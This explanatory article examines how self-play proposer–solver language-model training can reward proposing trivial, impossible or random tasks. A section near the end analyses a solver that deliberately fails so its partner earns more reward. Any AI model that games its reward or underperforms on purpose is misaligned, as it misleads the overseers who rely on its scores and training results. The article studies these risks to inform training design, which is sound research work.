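# Learners That Generate Their Own Training Tasks and the Incentive to Propose Easy Problems

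## How a learner sets and solves its own tasks

Some machine-learning systems train on problems that they make up. One part of the system, the proposer, writes a task, such as a puzzle about what a short program will print. Another part, the solver, attempts it, and a checking procedure marks the attempt. Training on these marks makes the solver better at such tasks and makes the proposer more likely to write the kinds of task that earned it credit. The idea predates its use in language models. In asymmetric self-play, the proposer sets a task by carrying it out first, and PAIRED rewards the proposer for the gap between two solvers' scores. Since about 2025, many groups have applied the idea to language models that write their own mathematics and coding problems.

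A learner that sets its own tasks can keep supplying suitable problems as its solver improves. But measuring how much a task teaches takes a lot of computation, so designers usually reward the proposer for something easier to measure, such as how often the solver fails. A task can score well on that measure while teaching the solver nothing.

Depending on the paper, the proposer is also called Alice, the teacher, the adversary, the challenger or the conjecturer, and the solver is called Bob, the student, the protagonist or the prover.

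### Policies, rollouts and rewards

These learners are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, something scores what it did, and the score changes how it acts next time. The system's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. A language model's actions are tokens, the word fragments it produces one after another, and its policy assigns a probability to each possible next token. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the first token to the final answer, and the reward is its numerical score. Policy-gradient methods sample rollouts from the current policy and adjust the network's weights to make high-reward rollouts more likely and low-reward ones less likely. The curriculum is the order and mixture of tasks during training.

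When developers train chat models on human preferences, the reward comes from a second network trained to predict which answers people like. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced that network with a verifier, a function that checks whether the answer is right, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the simplest version, which *ReSyn* (2026) uses, each question has its own verifier, which returns 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. This suits mathematics with a known final answer, code that a computer can run, and formal proofs. Where no such program exists, some systems use a majority-vote label, the answer that most of the solver's own rollouts agree on, which counts as correct even though it can be wrong.

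The success rate, s, is the fraction of sampled rollouts on a task that the verifier accepts. It is a coarse estimate of p, the true probability that the solver succeeds. With eight rollouts, a solver that gets a task right one time in eight will fail every rollout about a third of the time.

### Why a unanimous result gives no gradient

A reward of 1 means little unless we know what the solver usually gets on that task. Policy-gradient methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, and use the difference, called the advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible actions always sum to one. The subtraction also makes the update less noisy.

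Older methods trained a separate network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with that network. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of rollouts on the same question (64 in that work) and uses the group's own average reward as the baseline. Leaving out some refinements that limit the size of each step, the update from one task with n rollouts is

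g = (1/n) · Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log π(oᵢ)

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout oᵢ, r̄ is the group average, and ∇ log π(oᵢ) is the direction in weight space that makes that rollout more probable. If k of the n rollouts are correct, each correct one has advantage 1 − k/n and each wrong one −k/n. Suppose the solver gets two right out of eight. The two correct rollouts get +0.75 each, the six wrong ones −0.25 each, and the weights move toward the first and away from the second.

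If all eight are right, the average is 1, and if all eight are wrong, it is 0. In both cases every difference from the average is 0, so the update is 0. DeepSeekMath also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, which rescales a nonzero update but cannot produce one when every difference is 0.

*DAPO* (2025), which presents an open-source training system, reports that the share of problems the solver got right on every rollout kept rising during training, so fewer and fewer problems in each batch contributed to learning. DAPO therefore discards problems with a success rate of 0 or 1 and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding this filter to a system that already had DAPO's other improvements raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 42 to 50.

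The result has two qualifications. Many implementations add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and that penalty can still change the weights when the task itself does not. The result also depends on each task having its own baseline. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, from *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), instead averages its baseline over all tasks of the same type, so a task that every rollout solves can still produce an update.

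Mishra and colleagues prove that GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. A right answer that the solver guessed gets the same reinforcement as one it reached by careful reasoning.

### Why anyone generates tasks

The supply of human-written problems is finite, and a capable solver gets mixed results on few of them. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar et al., 2026) pooled about 78,000 open mathematics problems from widely used training sets and gave each one eight times to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Only 12.2% of the problems got a mix of right and wrong answers. The model failed 6.3% on every attempt and solved the rest, roughly four in five, every time. A stronger model would presumably solve even more of them every time.

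The unanimous problems didn't help in training either. Lu and colleagues drew a sample of 6,922 problems with the same distribution of difficulty as the corpus, then trained one copy of the model on the whole sample and another on only the 862 problems in it that had mixed results. The copy trained on the smaller set performed better. But this kind of filter can only choose among existing problems, and it discards the hardest ones, which presumably require skills the solver lacks. Collecting new problems is getting harder as the internet's supply runs down. Hand-built problem generators exist, but Lu and colleagues complain that they cover few domains and often change a problem's surface details without changing the reasoning needed to solve it.

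Zhao and colleagues add a more speculative reason, that a system abler than people might have little to learn from tasks that people set.

A problem's difficulty, as measured by success rate, also depends on the solver and its token budget. When Lu and colleagues raised the response limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens on a harder portion of the same corpus, the share of problems that gpt-oss-120b never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. As the solver improves, a fixed collection of problems moves out of the useful range of difficulty. A proposer that learns alongside the solver could in principle adjust its tasks to match.

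### One round of the loop

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version in which the tasks are about Python programs. One round goes as follows.

1. Propose. The proposer reads a prompt and writes a short Python function together with an input for it.
2. Check. A Python interpreter runs the function on the input. If it runs without error, the output becomes the marked answer.
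3. Admit or reject. An admission gate decides whether the task enters the training pool. In the strict setting the program must give the same output on two separate runs.
4. Solve. The solver sees the function and the input, and predicts the output. It makes 16 attempts at each task on which it trains. A separate batch of eight attempts estimates how hard the proposer's task is.
5. Verify. The verifier compares each prediction with the marked answer and returns 1 or 0.
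6. Reward and update. The solver's reward is the verifier's mark. The proposer's reward is 1 − s, so a task on which six of the eight attempts succeed earns it 0.25. GRPO then updates both roles.

The gate determines which tasks the solver trains on, while the reward determines what kind of task the proposer writes next. The two are easy to confuse because both can depend on the same measurement. A gate can filter for difficulty as well as validity. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), for example, drops questions that the solver always answers correctly, then trains the solver on the rest. Depending on the design, a proposer may earn a reward for a task that the gate rejects, or no reward for one that it accepts.

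The proposer's update in step 6, like the solver's, depends on relative reward. Pu and colleagues sample 16 proposals from each proposer prompt and compare their rewards. A proposal is reinforced if it scores above the other proposals in its group, even if its reward is low. Over many rounds, a small, consistent advantage for one kind of task is enough to shift what the proposer writes.

### One network or two

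A single language model can play both roles, since writing a problem and answering one are both text generation. Pu and colleagues use one model with two prompts, and the Absolute Zero Reasoner also uses a single model for both roles. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) a special prompt turns the solver into the challenger. A model that sets its own questions may choose only ones it can already answer. *SPICE* (2025) deals with this by showing the model a source document when it writes a question but not when it answers.

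Other designs keep two sets of weights. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* trains a separate proposer and solver. In the questioner–solver framework of *Questioning the Questions* (2026), two models start as identical copies and take turns training. The solver's weights stay fixed while the questioner trains, and the questioner's stay fixed while it supplies the solver with problems. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains agents that answer questions by searching, also starts both roles from one base model and alternates between them. The choice can depend on the domain. *CompassPlay* (2026) shares one model between the roles for coding tasks but uses separate copies for proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

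When the proposer and solver are separate networks, a researcher can test whether training the proposer helps by comparing it with a frozen proposer, one whose weights stay fixed. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) builds its method on a frozen proposer. The proposer generates and mutates tasks, the solver's results determine which ones survive, and only the solver trains. When the proposer and solver share one network, that comparison can't be made cleanly. In one of CompassPlay's coding runs, the proposer gets no reward, but its proposals still change because training the solver alters the shared weights.

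### Five tasks

Five made-up tasks are useful for comparing rewards. In each task, the solver has to predict what a program will print, and the current solver has a true probability p of getting it right.

The trivial task prints 2 + 3, and the solver always gets it right. The learnable task runs a loop over a short list. The solver traces it correctly half the time and makes the kind of mistakes that practice removes. The hard but learnable task has several functions that call one another, and the solver gets it right one time in eight. The impossible task prints a cryptographic hash of a long string, a scrambled number that a computer produces instantly but the solver has no realistic chance of working out within its length limit. The random task prints the result of a fair coin flip. The verifier reruns the program for every attempt, so the solver is right half the time whether it answers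 heads or tails.

| Task | p | Chance that eight rollouts give mixed results | Can the solver improve by training on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 0% | No |
| Learnable | 1/2 | 99% | Yes |
| Hard but learnable | 1/8 | 66% | Yes |
| Impossible | 0 | 0% | No |
| Random answer | 1/2 | 99% | No |

The percentages come from the formula 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ with n = 8. More rollouts help with the hard task, which gives mixed results 88% of the time when n = 16.

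The random task almost always produces mixed results, so it passes any filter that removes unanimous tasks, and GRPO computes an update from it. But the verifier's marks don't depend on what the solver wrote, so the updates cancel out on average and each one is noise. The random task also has exactly the same success probability as the learnable task, so counting successes can't distinguish them, no matter how many rollouts there are. The hard task has a milder version of this problem, since about one in three groups of eight rollouts makes it look impossible.

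Training moves the proposer toward whichever of these five tasks earn the most reward, and which ones those are depends on how the reward is defined.

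## When the proposer gains from easy problems

Suppose the proposer receives the same reward as the solver. The trivial task, which prints 2 + 3, then gives the proposer the maximum reward of 1 on every rollout. The proposer would learn to write sums and the solver would get them all right, so both reward curves would be high even though the solver learned nothing. If the proposer instead receives a point for each failure, the impossible task gives it the most reward, because the solver never works out the hash.

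Rewarding the proposer when the solver fails does make tasks harder. In *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026), the proposer gets a higher reward when fewer of the solver's attempts succeed, and its questions got steadily harder during training. It has to build them from paths through a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, which limits how close to unanswerable they can get. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* puts fewer limits on its challenger, whose basic reward is minus the solver's average score. After 1,000 iterations, one of its prompts was a request for a working submarine that dives to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank, and some runs ended in "adversarial nonsense". Pu and colleagues reward the proposer with 1 − s. Without an admission gate, their proposer wrote programs whose output depended on incidental details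 such as how Python displays a decimal number, and the solver's accuracy fell almost to zero.

A designer might therefore want to combine the two rewards, so that the proposer gains from difficulty and the whole system gains from success. Whether this works depends on which role gets credit for what.

### The objective in *Absolute Zero*

Zhao and colleagues define the proposer's reward as

r_propose = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

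Since 1 − s is already 0 when s = 1, the exception only matters for tasks that the solver never gets right, whose reward drops from 1 to 0. The solver's reward is the usual 1 or 0. The overall objective is to maximize the average, over the tasks that the proposer writes, of

r_propose + λ · (average solver reward),

where λ is a nonnegative number that sets how much solving counts relative to proposing.

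The proposer chooses the tasks over which this average runs. An exact policy-gradient step on the objective would therefore multiply ∇ log π(τ), the direction that makes proposal τ more likely, by the whole sum, including λ times the solver's success. If we use the true probability p in place of the estimate s, a task that the solver sometimes gets right is worth

(1 − p) + λp = 1 + (λ − 1)p.

A trivial task is worth λ and an impossible one 0. For the made-up tasks introduced earlier, the totals are as follows.

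| Task | p | Proposer reward | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Learnable | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Hard but learnable | 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.94 | 1 | 1.125 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are calculated from the printed formula, not measured in a training run. When λ is above 1, the trivial task scores highest, even though the proposer's reward for it is zero. When λ is below 1, harder tasks score higher, up to the point where the solver never succeeds. At λ = 1, every solvable task scores the same, so the objective gives no guidance about difficulty. A random task that got past the system's check for repeatable output would score the same as the learnable one in every column.

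The tie at λ = 1 disappears once s comes from a finite number of rollouts. With eight rollouts, the solver will sometimes fail all eight attempts at a task it can sometimes do, and the proposer then gets no reward, so the expected proposer reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸. The λ = 1 totals become 1 for the trivial task, 0.996 for the learnable one and 0.66 for the hard one, so sampling noise favors easy problems.

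A better measure of learning wouldn't necessarily help. Zhao and colleagues intend r_propose to represent how much the model would improve by training on the task, and they use the success-rate formula as a practical substitute. Even a perfect measure would give the trivial task 0, but the second term would still add λ. If λ is large enough, the trivial task gets a higher total reward than any task that would teach the solver something.

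### How the implemented update assigns credit

The training procedure in the same work gives each response the reward for its own role and uses neither this sum nor λ. A valid proposal gets r_propose, a correct answer gets 1, a well-formatted response that is wrong gets −0.5, and a response with formatting errors gets −1. The update then subtracts a baseline from the reward and divides by a standard deviation, both computed separately for each of the six combinations of two roles and three task types.

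Suppose a batch of proposals contains one each of the trivial, learnable, hard and impossible tasks. Their rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.875 and 0, which average 0.34. The trivial and impossible proposals are each 0.34 below average, so the update makes them less likely. The learnable proposal is 0.16 above average and the hard one 0.53 above. If the update had used the full sum with λ = 2, the trivial proposal would have been 0.84 above average and the hard one slightly below.

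The role-specific reward removes the direct incentive to propose easy problems. The separate baselines matter less. They keep the solver's rewards from shifting the baseline for proposals, but a shared baseline would raise or lower the scores of all proposals together and wouldn't favour the easy ones.

λ could also be read more charitably, as a weight on the solver's share of the update. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* has a coefficient of that kind. It computes a separate loss for each role, multiplies the challenger's by a constant and adds the two. The constant changes how fast the challenger learns but has no effect on which tasks score best.

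The same system deliberately mixes the two roles' interests elsewhere. To stop the slide into nonsense, it has a copy of the original model rate each exchange on a seven-point scale and adds the rating to both roles' rewards. Two of the seven points concern the question and five concern the answer, so the challenger's reward now rises when the solver answers well. This gives the challenger a small incentive to ask answerable questions, and therefore easy ones. The incentive seems to have done no harm in this system, since training could continue more or less indefinitely once the rating was added. The challenger's reward also still includes minus the solver's score, which favors harder questions.

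Training runs of the Absolute Zero Reasoner fit the implemented update better than the printed objective with a large λ. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) collected 800 output-prediction questions from different points in training and had two models answer each one eight times. The later questions had lower success rates and drew longer answers, which is good evidence against a drift toward easy problems in that system. But because the same two models answered questions from every stage, the results don't show how hard each question was for the solver that trained on it. That solver could still have found the questions easier over time if it improved faster than they got harder.

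### Weights that both roles share

In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, one network plays both roles, so an update to the solver also changes what the proposer writes. In several systems, training one role has affected performance in the other. *D²Evo* (2026) tested each role at the other's job. After the first round of training, its questioner was worse at mathematics than the base model, though later rounds of questioner training mostly preserved the gains from solver training. Questions written by the solver passed the acceptance test about as often as the questioner's, or more often.

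Wingard's *reproducing absolute zero* describes a less successful case, in which a team of three spent about five days on a small replication with a 3-billion-parameter model and a narrow class of number-theory problems. The proposer's reward stayed low until around step 180, when the model learned to format its proposals. The solver's accuracy on held-out problems dropped at the same time. Wingard guesses that learning one format disturbed the other, and that accuracy might have recovered in a longer run.

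In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to plant bugs in real software and to repair them. When they trained only the bug-planting role, the model got worse at repairs.

So training one role can help or hurt the other, but none of these results shows it making the problems easier. There is also reason not to expect it to do so systematically. If a solver update happens to make easy proposals more likely, the next proposer update will push against that as long as easy proposals score below average. This side effect would build up only if something rewarded it.

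### Credit across rounds and between models

A proposed task affects later rounds as well as its own. It changes the solver's weights, and in the Absolute Zero Reasoner it also joins a store of past tasks, from which the system later draws examples to show the proposer. Valid tasks enter the store even if they earned no reward, so a trivial task can influence later proposals. The proposer's update doesn't account for these effects, because the reward for a proposal comes only from the current solver.

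A designer could instead sum the proposer's reward over several rounds. A proposer rewarded for the solver's success would then gain by steering later rounds toward easy tasks, while one rewarded for the solver's failure would gain by keeping the solver weak. For example, under the 1 − s rule, the learnable task and the coin-flip task both give the proposer a reward of 0.5 in the current round. But the solver improves only at the learnable task, so the coin flip gives the proposer more reward over many rounds.

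*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a general version of this problem, in which learners can raise their score either by doing the job better or by changing the data they will face later. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately if it drives away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. Such an incentive can exist without affecting behaviour, because the training algorithm never connects the later gain to the earlier action. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive hidden, and they built small tests to find out what reveals it.

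One test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always scores half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round. The training is meant to make the learner care only about the current round, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it has picked up the hidden incentive and fails the test.

Learners trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and, after every T rounds, overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even when T was 1 and selection used only a single round's reward. This is probably because ranking whole learners by reward favours cooperators,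 since a learner that always cooperates scores 0 per round and one that always defects scores −1/2. Within the current round, though, either learner gets a higher reward by defecting than by cooperating.

Control experiments separated two causes of cooperation. When the outer loop used REINFORCE to maximize reward summed over the last T rounds, learners cooperated only if T was greater than 1. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each move's value, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with no outer loop and no weight on future reward. Its past and current moves tended to match, so it credited cooperation with points that came from cooperating the round before.

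Most proposer–solver systems use updates that look more like those of the learners that passed. GRPO and the Absolute Zero Reasoner's method compare proposals given to the same solver at the same moment, so no proposal can score higher just because it was made when the solver was strong. Summing the proposer's reward over rounds would remove this protection.

Selecting among whole models could bring back the incentive to propose easy problems, even if the designers removed it from each update. Designers might train several proposer–solver pairs and keep copies of whichever has the highest solver reward. A pair that writes trivial tasks and solves them all would then beat a pair that writes learnable tasks and solves half, although the winning solver has learned nothing. If the score is the sum of the two roles' rewards, both pairs get 1, as in the λ = 1 column of the table. Picking hyperparameters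 or checkpoints by training reward is a mild version of the same thing. Scoring the candidates on a fixed set of outside problems avoids this problem.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from its own earlier moves. It brought cooperation down to near the baseline in most settings, though with ten learners and T = 1 they still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in a toy news recommender, where population-based training raised accuracy faster and also shifted the simulated users' interests faster and further. The equivalent for self-generated tasks would be to rotate proposers among solvers. Nobody seems to have published an experiment of this kind on models that write their own problems, so the risk from outer-loop selection is inferred from much simpler learners.

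### A solver that fails on purpose

If the proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, the solver could also raise the proposer's reward by deliberately getting answers wrong, provided it got at least one right.

The printed Absolute Zero objective would encourage a model to solve fewer tasks on purpose when λ is below 1, because both roles use the same weights and r_propose depends on how well the solver does. With λ = 0.5, a model that solves the learnable task half the time scores 0.75 in total, but it would score 0.94 if it held itself back to one success in eight. The implemented update doesn't have this effect, because it scores each answer only on whether it is right and treats the proposer's reward as a fixed number attached to the proposal. Wei and colleagues likewise give each repair attempt +1 or −1, regardless of what the bug-planting role earns. In analysing how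 that role might exploit the game, they note that the solver could do worse on purpose but "has no incentive to".

Deliberate failure would therefore need another cause. It could arise if an outer loop selected models by the proposer's reward, or if a model worked out how its own training operates and had some reason to interfere. No one appears to have reported a solver failing on purpose in a proposer–solver loop, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the success rate alone doesn't distinguish deliberate failure from difficulty with the task. One test would be to compare the solver's results on its partner's tasks with its results on equivalent tasks from elsewhere.

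### Runs that drifted to easy problems

*When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Allen and Stäblein, is the most direct report of a collapse into easy problems. It used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The proposer and solver were separate copies of a model with half a billion parameters. The project used only one random seed and 50 test problems, so its numbers are rough.

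In one run, the proposer earned a reward only for puzzles that the solver got right between 5% and 75% of the time. Allen and Stäblein trained the proposer with 20 times the learning rate of their cautious run and a twentieth of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The solver's success rate on the proposed puzzles rose to nearly 100%, and the proposer's reward fell to zero.

So the proposer ended up writing easy problems that earned it no reward. A bad incentive can't explain that, but the shape of the reward may explain why the proposer got stuck. Once every puzzle in a batch is too easy, every proposal scores 0 and the update vanishes. Large, weakly restrained updates could easily push a proposer to that point. A rising success rate also doesn't prove that the puzzles got easier, since the solver was improving at the same time. Allen and Stäblein report that this run's solver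 covered fewer of the test problems than before reinforcement learning, but they tested it with a tight length limit, and in 269 of 271 failures it reached the limit before giving an answer.

Another of their runs, which used gentler updates and a reward that peaked at a success rate of 0.4, went the opposite way. On the steps where the proposer produced any usable puzzles, the solver got only 17% right on average. Most of the proposed puzzles had no solution. A batching error also discarded the solvable puzzles whenever there were fewer than eight, which left the proposer with no reward on 71% of steps. Fixing the error brought the success rate up to the target range, but the resulting solver got 46% of test problems right on a single attempt, compared with 55% for one trained on a fixed set of puzzles.

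A reward computed without running the solver during training could also favor easy problems. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) avoid running the solver by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a frozen model's internal activations and predicts whether a task is in the useful range of difficulty. Their main method raised the share of coding tasks in that range for a 3-billion-parameter solver from 10.1% to 20.0%. But when they trained the generator against a single fixed probe, it ended up producing tasks on only one topic. Using the lowest score from several probes reduced the problem. If a probe wrongly gave high scores to some kind of trivial task, the generator could drift toward it in the same way, and the reward would not correct the error until someone ran the solver again.

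Sometimes the proposer is inclined toward easy tasks from the outset. When Wei and colleagues simply asked their model to introduce a bug, it tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned less from these than from any other kind of bug they tried. This happened even though their reward penalizes bugs that the solver always fixes. Telling the model to delete substantial pieces of code produced harder bugs and a better solver, and mixing in bugs made by undoing past changes to the software worked better still.

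## Rewards based on how often the solver succeeds

The proposer's reward favors trivial tasks, such as sums, if it rises with the solver's success, and impossible ones, such as reversing hashes, if it rises with the solver's failure. The most common remedy is to reward tasks that the solver gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. This reward can be computed from the verifier's marks alone, and it is lowest for trivial and impossible tasks. Designers differ on how much to reward the tasks in between.

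### Five versions of the reward

The simplest method rewards the proposer for tasks on which the solver's success rate falls within a fixed band. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to reach target positions. They counted a target as suitable if the robot's current policy reached it between 10% and 90% of the time. Their proposer, Goal GAN, has one network that learns from the latest results to recognize suitable targets and another that learns to produce targets the first classifies as suitable. A four-legged robot in a maze learned faster this way than with random targets, even though only about 20% of the targets were in the band at any time. A version that imitated every target tried in the previous round, suitable or not, did worse, so the band itself helped. Any lower limit below 25% and any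 upper limit above 75% gave essentially the same result.

A band reward gives the same score to every task on which the solver's success rate falls within a set range, and zero to all others. The proposer therefore has no reason to prefer one task over another within the range. Because tasks outside the range all score zero, Allen and Stäblein's Countdown proposer could get stuck on easy puzzles.

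*Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) bases the proposer's reward on how many steps the solver takes instead of its success rate. The proposer picks a square in a grid world, and the solver has to change what is on it, for instance by walking there or opening a door. The proposer gets +α if the solver succeeds after at least t\* steps, and −β if it succeeds sooner or never. The threshold t\* goes up by one whenever the solver reaches its goal in more than t\* steps ten times in a row, so more goals count as too easy as the solver improves. The proposer therefore does best with goals that the solver always reaches but needs at least t\* steps to reach.

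AMIGo earned some reward in two hard environments where every competing method earned none, although in the hardest it succeeded in only one run out of five. Campero and colleagues also tried smoother rewards, which did worse. A bell-shaped reward centered on t\* solved only the two easiest of six environments. A reward that rose steadily up to t\* and then decayed solved none, perhaps because it gave partial credit for quick goals. The threshold wasn't enough alone, since AMIGo also failed to solve the four harder environments when they removed either the bonus for finishing the environment's real task or the bonus for choosing squares whose contents vary between episodes.

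The other three versions are formulas in the success rate, p. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) defines the learnability of a task as p(1 − p) and uses it to select environments rather than to train a proposer. The formula comes from Tzannetos and colleagues, who derived it for two simple learning settings in which choosing the task with the highest p(1 − p) gives the greatest expected improvement at each step. Rutherford and colleagues also argue informally that the solver needs a success to learn from, which happens with probability p, and that 1 − p is how much it could still improve.

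*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward 1 − 2·|s − 1/2|, which rises linearly from 0 at s = 0 to 1 at s = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at s = 1. R-Zero has no verifier for its questions, so it uses the share of ten answers that agree with the most common one as s.

The last is the proposer reward from Absolute Zero, which is 1 − s when the solver's success rate s is between 0 and 1, and zero at both ends. *CompassPlay* describes it as a common difficulty reward. Zhao and colleagues write that it rewards moderately difficult tasks the most, but their formula gives the highest reward at the lowest success rate above zero.

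### The five example tasks under each reward

The table shows each reward for the five made-up tasks, using the true probability p in place of the estimate s. The step-threshold row uses α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, the values that worked best for Campero and colleagues, and assumes that the solver is quick only on the trivial task.

| Reward | Trivial, p = 1 | Learnable, p = 1/2 | Hard but learnable, p = 1/8 | Impossible, p = 0 | Random answer, p = 1/2 |
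|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure success, p | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pure failure, 1 − p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Band from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Step threshold | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.175 | −0.3 | −0.3 to 0.2 |
| p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Straight lines to a peak at 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 − p, zero at both ends | 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.5 |

The five intermediate-difficulty rewards all rank the trivial and impossible tasks last, but they differ in how much they give the hard task. It earns a quarter as much as the learnable task under the straight-line reward, 44% as much under p(1 − p), the same under the band and 75% more under the cut-off reward.

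The random task ties with the learnable one in every row except possibly the step threshold, where its score depends on how long the solver works before guessing. If the solver guessed immediately, the task would look too easy, but a proposer could prevent this by putting a long calculation before the coin flip.

### Why one half

The argument for a peak at one half starts with the variance of the solver's reward. A reward r that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has mean p. Since r² = r, its variance is p − p² = p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p = 1/2.

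Policy-gradient methods weight each rollout by its advantage, so a wider spread of rewards produces larger updates. *Learning at the Right Pace* (2026) shows that in a group of n rollouts the average squared advantage is (1 − 1/n)·p(1 − p), before any division by the standard deviation.

DeepSeekMath's version of GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which is about √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. A correct rollout then has advantage (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and occurs with probability p. A wrong one has advantage −p/√(p(1 − p)) and occurs with probability 1 − p. Ignoring signs, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, get an average advantage of

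p · (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) + (1 − p) · p/√(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p)).

This also peaks at 1/2, where it equals 1, but the curve is flatter, so the hard task reaches 66% of the maximum, against 44% for the plain variance. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) argues that, to a first approximation, the division makes all questions with mixed results equally useful for learning. If so, a designer who trains the solver with standard GRPO has less reason to target a success rate of exactly 1/2.

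*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) lists five measures of the learning signal that all peak at a success rate of 50%, assuming a fixed task, independent rollouts and a binary reward. One is the number of pairs made up of one correct and one wrong rollout. Eight rollouts contain 16 such pairs if four are correct, but only seven if one is. Another is the entropy of the reward, which measures how unpredictable the verifier's verdict is. All five measures depend only on the success rate and treat right and wrong symmetrically, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

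### From larger updates to better learning

Recent theory tries to connect the variance to actual improvement, since a large update isn't necessarily useful. *Prompt replay* (2026) follows earlier work by Foster and colleagues in treating the expected improvement from a small enough step as roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. That squared length is at most the reward variance times a factor that measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its weights. If this factor is similar across tasks, the upper limit on improvement from one step is proportional to p(1 − p). A task with p near 0 or 1 can then produce little improvement in one step, while a task with p = 1/2 could produce a lot or none. Chen and colleagues make a similar assumption when they use the size of the advantage as a stand-in for the size of the gradient.

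A lower bound would be more useful, because it would guarantee some learning. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) come close to providing one in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They consider training with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. They then measure the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions, between the starting model and the best possible policy under that penalty. According to their proposition, this divergence is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), so the bound is highest at p = 1/2.

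The inequality is false as stated. Bae and colleagues' own exact expression for the divergence is

log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β.

At p = 1/2 this equals log cosh(1/(2β)), which is always smaller than the 1/(8β²) that the bound requires. With β = 1 the two are close, at 0.120 and 0.125. With β = 0.1 they are 4.3 and 12.5, and the exact divergence peaks at 6.7 near p = 0.1. So the variance is a good approximation only when the penalty weight is large. Huang and colleagues cite the same bound as the theoretical motivation for R-Zero's reward, but train with a penalty weight of only 0.01.

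Even a correct bound of this kind would measure how far the solver is from the best policy, not how fast it learns. On a hard task, the solver can be far from that policy and still learn slowly, because it rarely produces a correct answer to reinforce.

The experiments give stronger support for training on problems of intermediate difficulty than this proof does. Bae and colleagues kept only problems whose success rate fell in a band centered on one half, and replaced the rest so that every batch stayed full. This raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks over ordinary GRPO by 4.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. The filtered runs overtook ordinary GRPO in fewer than half as many updates.

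Chen and colleagues used the average size of the advantage to decide which category of problem to train on next. Their method began with easier categories and moved to harder ones as the model improved. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it beat random ordering on all three kinds of puzzle when tested at the hardest level, which was left out of training. On Countdown, for example, accuracy rose from 48% to 54%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, random ordering did slightly better on two of the three.

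Both experiments selected from existing problems with definite answers, which is easier than rewarding a proposer that can write anything. Chae and colleagues tested the reward in a proposer–solver loop by replacing the Absolute Zero Reasoner's cut-off reward with the straight-line reward that peaks at one half. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that R-Zero's gains must come from its other components. That is a lot to infer from one comparison in a different system, but the result is still evidence against the idea that moving the peak to one half helps by itself.

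### How the number of rollouts changes the target

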